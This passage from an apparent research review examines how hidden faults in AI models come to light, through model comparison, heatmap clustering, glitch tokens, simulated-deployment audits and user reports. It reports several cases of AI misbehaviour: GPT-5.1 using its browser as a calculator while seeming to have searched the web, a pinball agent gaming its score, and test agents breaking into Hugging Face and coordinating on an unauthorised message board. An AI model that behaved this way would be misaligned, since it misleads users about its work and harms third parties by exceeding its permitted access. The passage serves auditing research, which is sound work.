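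Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features because of earlier research. Only the copyright feature reflected a difference in behaviour they hadn't known about.

These examples came from more than 5,000 active, interpretable features reserved for Qwen and more than 4,000 reserved for Llama. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 251 and 351 of them, respectively, as important, but most of these concerned familiar dangers such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many appeared in both models' reserved lists, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways. A random sample of the features with the highest exclusivity scores included one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen.

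*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains one cause of such false alarms. Two models can represent the same concept along different directions, and a dictionary method may then list it as exclusive to one of them. The absence of a feature also doesn't prove that the other model lacks the concept or can't be steered towards the same behaviour. A feature listed as exclusive is therefore only a reason to ask both models some questions.

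The results also varied between training runs. In three runs that differed only in their random starting point, the broad feature for alignment with the Chinese government appeared every time. The features for American exceptionalism, Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in two runs, and a feature about the origins of COVID-19 appeared in only one. An auditor who trains a single dictionary could therefore miss a feature that another run would find.

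Each crosscoder comparison took about 24 hours on three H100 chips to collect activations, 24 hours on one chip to train the crosscoder, and around 500,000 queries to Claude to interpret its features. With one prompt per turn, the output-based agent's 50 runs involve at most 5,000 answers from the two models. The crosscoder could in principle reveal something that never appears in answers to ordinary prompts, but its main findings all concern behaviour that a direct question would bring out.

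### Grading the finds

Few of these finds would count as problems that nobody was looking for. In the table, the judgements about severity, and about what a reader would notice in 300 answers to ordinary prompts, are estimates:

| Find | Evidence that it is true | New? | A problem? | Visible in 300 ordinary answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tables and equations, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite preview | Counts | Yes | No | Tables yes, equations only by counting |
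| Elias Thorne, Gemini 3 Flash | Spot checks | Unclear | Minor | Yes, if several are stories |
| Misplaced crisis-line details, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spot checks | Unclear | Minor | Only with dangerous requests |
| Misread line break, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Spot checks | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
| Looser refusals, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Spot checks | Unclear | Possibly serious | Only with dangerous requests |
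| Frequent emojis, Qwen 2.5 | Test on 50 prompts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Midjourney prompts, OLMo | A few training examples | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Alignment with the Chinese government, Qwen3 | Steering and earlier research | No | Yes | Only with political questions |
| Copyright refusals, GPT-OSS-20B | Steering and direct requests | To the researchers | Probably intended | Only with requests for lyrics or book passages |

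If a behaviour appears on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance that it appears at least once in 300 answers is $1-(1-p)^{300}$, which is 95% when $p$ is 1% and 26% when $p$ is 0.1%. The reader also has to recognise it. A reader would see nothing unusual in one hero named Elias Thorne, but would soon notice the repeated name after asking for ten stories about brave firefighters and doctors. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ends every answer with a line break, which a reader can't see but a short program would detect.

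The misread line break comes closest to meeting the four conditions for an unsought problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash was built for use, programmers often paste code that has lost its indentation, and the agent's instructions didn't mention line breaks. However, the seed prompts included a request to find a bug in Python, which gave the agent an easy way to find the fault. The finding still lacks confirmation from outside Google DeepMind. Crediting the method would also require giving a single-model agent the same 50 runs. That agent might well find the fault too, since failing to spot a bug is wrong whatever another model does.

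The clearly new behaviours were mostly harmless, and people already test for most of the more harmful ones. Safety teams routinely measure refusals, and researchers had studied the politics of Chinese models before anyone trained the crosscoder.

### Faults that both models share

Any method that looks for differences between two models will miss faults that both show equally. Suppose the airline's old and new chatbots both give Polish customers the wrong refund rule 30% of the time. The expected difference is zero, however many Polish questions an auditor asks. A judge that has to choose between the two models will pick each half the time, so its accuracy is 50% and the combined score, $f(2\,\mathrm{acc}-1)$, is zero whatever the frequency. A judge that may answer "neither" will often do so, which lowers the frequency as well.

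A crosscoder has the same problem, because it would place such a fault among its shared features, where an auditor looking for differences has no reason to search.

In Google DeepMind's single-model check, the agent examining the model with altered Python indentation reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby, and that the vampires and chefs were almost always called Elias. The agent scored zero because nobody had planted this pattern, but it may well have been right. The comparison agent had little chance of reporting the names, since its two models differed only in the rewritten code.

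Models from different companies share many habits, so comparing a model with a competitor's may not avoid the blind spot. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models four times each to pick a word, and 27 answered "serendipity" at least once. The chance that two models picked at random from the 44 had both given that answer is 37%. Comparing two such models might show that one gives it more often, but not that the habit itself is odd. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) studied 32 models from six families and found that the families' answers were becoming more alike, so competitors' models may become less useful for comparisons.

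Gradual changes can escape notice too. Suppose the share of wrong refund answers rises from 2% to 12% over ten releases, by one percentage point each time. With 1,000 answers from each version, a rise from 4% to 5% is about the size of the random error, so comparing neighbouring releases would probably never reveal it. If the company had kept the earliest model, comparing it with the latest would reveal the increase, but not the 2% of answers that were wrong from the beginning.

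## Unsought problems that did come to light, and how they were found

Another way to judge these methods is to look at who or what first revealed real problems. In two well-documented cases, clustering gave the first sign of a problem. In the clearest accounts from 2025 and 2026, the first sign came from users, employees or an outside victim.

### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

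*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches of a picture. The two were almost equally good at ranking pictures with horses above pictures without, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier.

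The researchers wanted to know how much each classifier relied on an object's surroundings. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score among the pixels of the picture. It starts from the final score and works backwards. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, then unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

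For example, if two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the classifier's score. A heatmap of them shows which parts of the picture produced that score.

On pictures of boats, the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest on the water. The researchers had set out to measure this kind of reliance on surroundings. On a picture of a horse, nearly all the relevance was in the bottom-left corner, where they looked closely and saw a copyright tag. The average heatmap for the horse class was also bright in that corner, so the pattern was not limited to this picture.

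Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, tested the case further. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting the tag out greatly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's decision but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it "horse" instead of "car".

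High accuracy had hidden the fault because the test pictures contained the same tags as the training pictures. Anyone could have spotted the tags by looking through the horse pictures, but according to Lapuschkin and colleagues nobody had. The heatmaps therefore deserve credit, but people found the fault by reading them, and clustering came later.

### Clustering the heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort them into groups. A program computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size and measures how similar they are. It then computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. In a common version of this technique, each entry off the diagonal is minus the similarity of two heatmaps, and the diagonal entries make every row sum to zero.

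Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. Two small values followed by a jump, called an eigengap, indicate two groups. A large eigengap suggests the classifier has several distinct ways of recognising the class. A person then needs to look only at the groups, and doesn't need a list of known faults.

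For horses, SpRAy found four groups. The Fisher-vector classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and similar surroundings in another. In the other two, it relied on the copyright tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. The researchers already knew about this fault. SpRAy separated the tagged pictures into two groups because the tag's position differed, which suggests that a shortcut appearing in a different place in every picture might not form a group at all.

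The new discovery was that the deep network had learned to use plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program had padded the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, but a large eigengap later drew attention to the aeroplane class. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

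The aeroplane case is good evidence for clustering, because people had looked at the same kind of heatmap without success. But the case doesn't meet all four conditions for an unsought problem, because the fault came from fine-tuning that the researchers had done themselves for a study, and the same researchers confirmed it.

In another experiment, a network learned to play a pinball video game, and its heatmaps gradually stopped highlighting the flippers. When the researchers examined those games, they saw that the network was nudging the table so that the ball kept crossing a scoring switch. The heatmaps were less necessary here, because anyone watching a game would have seen the same thing.

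### Words that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found a fault in OpenAI's models while trying to generate prompts that would make a language model produce a chosen output. Their method relied on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They explored this with k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. To see what a group was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre.

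The same few strange tokens kept coming up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that these were the tokens with the shortest vectors. Many of them were in fact among the closest to the average of all 50,257 tokens. The pair learned little from a web search, so they asked ChatGPT about the tokens. It answered "distribute" when they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp".

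They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token, and discarded those it repeated correctly. That left a few thousand, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them. About 241 of these were fragments that it completed, such as "bsite", which became "website". With the other 133 or so, the models evaded the request, produced unrelated words or insulted the user. For example, GPT-3 replied "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot".

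Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a partial explanation. The developers had built the list of tokens from text scraped from the web but trained the models on a more carefully selected collection, so some strings were common enough in the scraped text to become tokens but hardly appeared in training. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a Reddit username. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a follow-up, traced "quickShip" and several other tokens to what looked like the code of a shopping website.

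The mathematics of training shows why such tokens might cluster together. GPT-2 uses one table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them. If $u_w$ is the vector for token $w$, and $h$ is the model's final activation, then plain gradient descent on a prediction changes the vector by

$$\Delta u_w = \eta\,(y_w - p_w)\,h.$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability the model gave to $w$, $y_w$ is 1 if $w$ was the next token and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a token that never appears, $y_w$ is always 0, so every step pushes its vector away from $h$. All these tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so their vectors drift in the same direction.

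This explains the groups, but not why they lie close to the overall average. Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for that either. In a model with separate tables for reading and predicting, the reading vector of a missing token gets no such pushes and stays closer to where it started, so the pattern that led to the discovery may look different in other models. But neither kind of model has had practice producing the token, so we should expect both to struggle to repeat it.

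Glitch tokens come closest to meeting all four conditions. OpenAI had built the models for use, nobody had specified the behaviour, and it occurred in unaltered models on strings a user might copy from a web page. The problem appeared to be fixed in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023. The harm was minor because few people would type these strings, and those who did would usually just get a baffling answer.

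A program that asked a model to repeat every token would have exposed the fault without using embeddings, but Rumbelow and Watkins ran such a test only after the clusters gave them a reason to. They had no access to GPT-3's weights, but GPT-2 uses the same list of tokens and its weights are public, so they could use GPT-2 to find tokens to test in GPT-3.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) turned the lucky find into a systematic search for tokens that appear rarely or never in a model's training data. Its detector uses the model's weights to pick out suspicious tokens, then prompts the model to check them. According to the study, people had already seen such tokens in various models but had no consistent way to identify them. A developer can run a check like this on every new model.

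### A browser used as a calculator

Chatbot developers have access to people's real conversations with their models, which most outsiders lack. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI can use these conversations to simulate a new model's deployment. They take ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model estimates how often each known kind occurs.

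The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers know of only one significant new form of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT over that period, which they call calculator hacking and classify as reward hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This could matter to users who trust an answer more because the model seems to have looked it up.

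The method did not catch calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues claim that an audit of simulated conversations "would have surfaced" it, based on an analysis done after the release. That analysis shows that the audit can recover a behaviour already present in live conversations, which is easier than detecting one in advance. They call the result limited evidence because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour.

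Later results for GPT-5.4 give another reason for caution. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. They expected their planned post-release checks of GPT-5.4 to catch any new behaviour that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 answers. If an audit of simulated answers had the same threshold, and the simulation understated a new behaviour as badly as this one, the audit could miss something that users encountered in 35 of every 100,000 answers.

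Rarer problems are even harder to find, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The ChatGPT sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attachments, and traffic from companies that build their own products on the models. Conversations with an airline's Polish customers would probably be in that last group.

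Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Kempf and colleagues used to compare models. Rates estimated from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates estimated from recent ChatGPT conversations.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a stranger problem, ChatGPT's growing use of words like "goblin", to its cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar with them, so OpenAI began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers and asked for the investigation to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

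With GPT-5.4, both users and employees noticed many more creatures. A second investigation found that they were concentrated among people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per response was therefore about

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

times as high with the Nerdy personality as without it.

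OpenAI then compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, possibly because developers sometimes reuse a model's answers as training examples for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it.

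People noticed this problem first, then explained it by counting words and comparing rewards. The account doesn't mention any tool that examines activations. The goblins did little harm, but the same mechanism could spread a worse habit from one setting to the whole model.

An automatic comparison of word counts between releases might have detected the rise without any complaints, but only with a large sample. Suppose "goblin" had appeared in one answer in 10,000 before GPT-5.1. A rise of 175% would make it 2.75 in 10,000. With 1,000 answers from each model, a comparison would probably not find the word in either set. With a million from each, it would find about 100 and 275 uses, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A developer has that many conversations, but the comparisons of released Gemini models used far fewer.

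### An intrusion that the victim reported first

The most serious case first became known outside the company responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyber attacks, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident, published in August.

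The victim had gone public four days before OpenAI made the connection. In a separate investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Much of the evidence was therefore in ordinary text, but no person could have read that many messages in time without software.

The testers were checking whether the models could hack, and did not plan a real attack on another company. Still, this is an unusual example of an unsought problem, because the models were refusing less often than they normally would for a customer.

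### Who noticed first

The cases differ in what gave the first sign and in how strong the confirmation is:

| Case | First signal | How the signal arose | Confirmation | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag on horses | A bright corner in a heatmap | People read heatmaps | Removing the tag, and adding it to a car | It made the benchmark score misleading |
| Padding around aeroplanes | A large eigengap | Clustering of heatmaps | Changing the padding | Only in a research model |
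| Glitch tokens | Strange tokens near the centres of clusters | Clustering of embeddings for another purpose | Asking models to repeat the tokens, and a later study | A little |
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 | The audit came after release | Simulated conversations | Rates in live conversations | It could mislead users |
| Goblins, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Complaints from users, and a few goblins that a researcher had seen | Ordinary use | Word counts and an analysis of rewards | Harmless, but it exposed a faulty reward |
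| Attack on Hugging Face | The victim's disclosure | A real intrusion | Investigations by OpenAI and METR | Yes, seriously |

In these accounts, the first sign of a problem never came from a sparse autoencoder or a steering search. When it came from an unsupervised method, that method was a simple form of clustering, and the faults were either minor or confined to a research model.

This tally doesn't show that reading outputs is the better method, because ChatGPT's users read an enormous number of answers and only a few researchers search models' activations. Even if an hour with a white-box tool were a hundred times as productive as an hour of ordinary use, users would probably still notice most problems first. The tally also favours problems that anyone can see. A model that gave worse advice to one group of people would draw fewer complaints than one that kept mentioning goblins.

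### The searches that nobody publishes

Researchers are much more likely to write up a surprising discovery than a month of searching that found nothing. Readers see the successes without knowing how many attempts there were, which makes it hard to judge a method.

Suppose one method finds a real problem in 10% of the models it examines, and another in only 1%. If researchers try each method on 200 models and publish only the successes, the first is almost certain to produce at least one published discovery, but the second also has an 87% chance, since $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$. A single published success therefore barely distinguishes the two methods.

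Naming 20 models in advance, examining all of them and reporting every result would be much more informative. The good method would then have a 61% chance of finding problems in at least two models, compared with 1.7% for the poor method. Either approach to reporting may yield few discoveries, but with this one the reader knows how many attempts produced them.

A discovery made by chance while using a tool is weaker evidence for the tool than one made by a routine that others can repeat. Rumbelow and Watkins weren't using k-means to look for faults, so their discovery is little evidence of how often clustering embeddings reveals one. The later detector is easier to judge, because anyone can run it on a new model and count the tokens it catches and its false alarms. SpRAy is in between, because its steps are repeatable but one new shortcut in one benchmark is too little evidence to estimate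 a success rate.

Hindsight causes a similar problem when someone runs a tool on an old model and reports that the tool would have found a behaviour that is already known. Knowing the answer makes the right candidate easy to spot, as it did in the steering tests, so a blind audit of the old model would be a fairer test.

Selective publication can also hide successes. A company may use an internal tool to find a serious fault, fix it before release and never mention it, perhaps because describing it would embarrass the company or help an attacker. Such a fault is much harder to write about publicly than a model's talk of goblins. The published record could therefore understate what developers' methods find, especially for dangerous behaviours, and nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

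Registering predictions in advance reduces some of this uncertainty. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They predicted that their simulation would be more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. It was closer on 11 of 20 kinds but no better on average, so the prediction failed. They also found a copying error that had favoured their method, corrected it, and reported the weaker result. Without registration, they could have reported only their successes, such as predicting the direction of most of the larger changes, and readers could not have known about the failed prediction.
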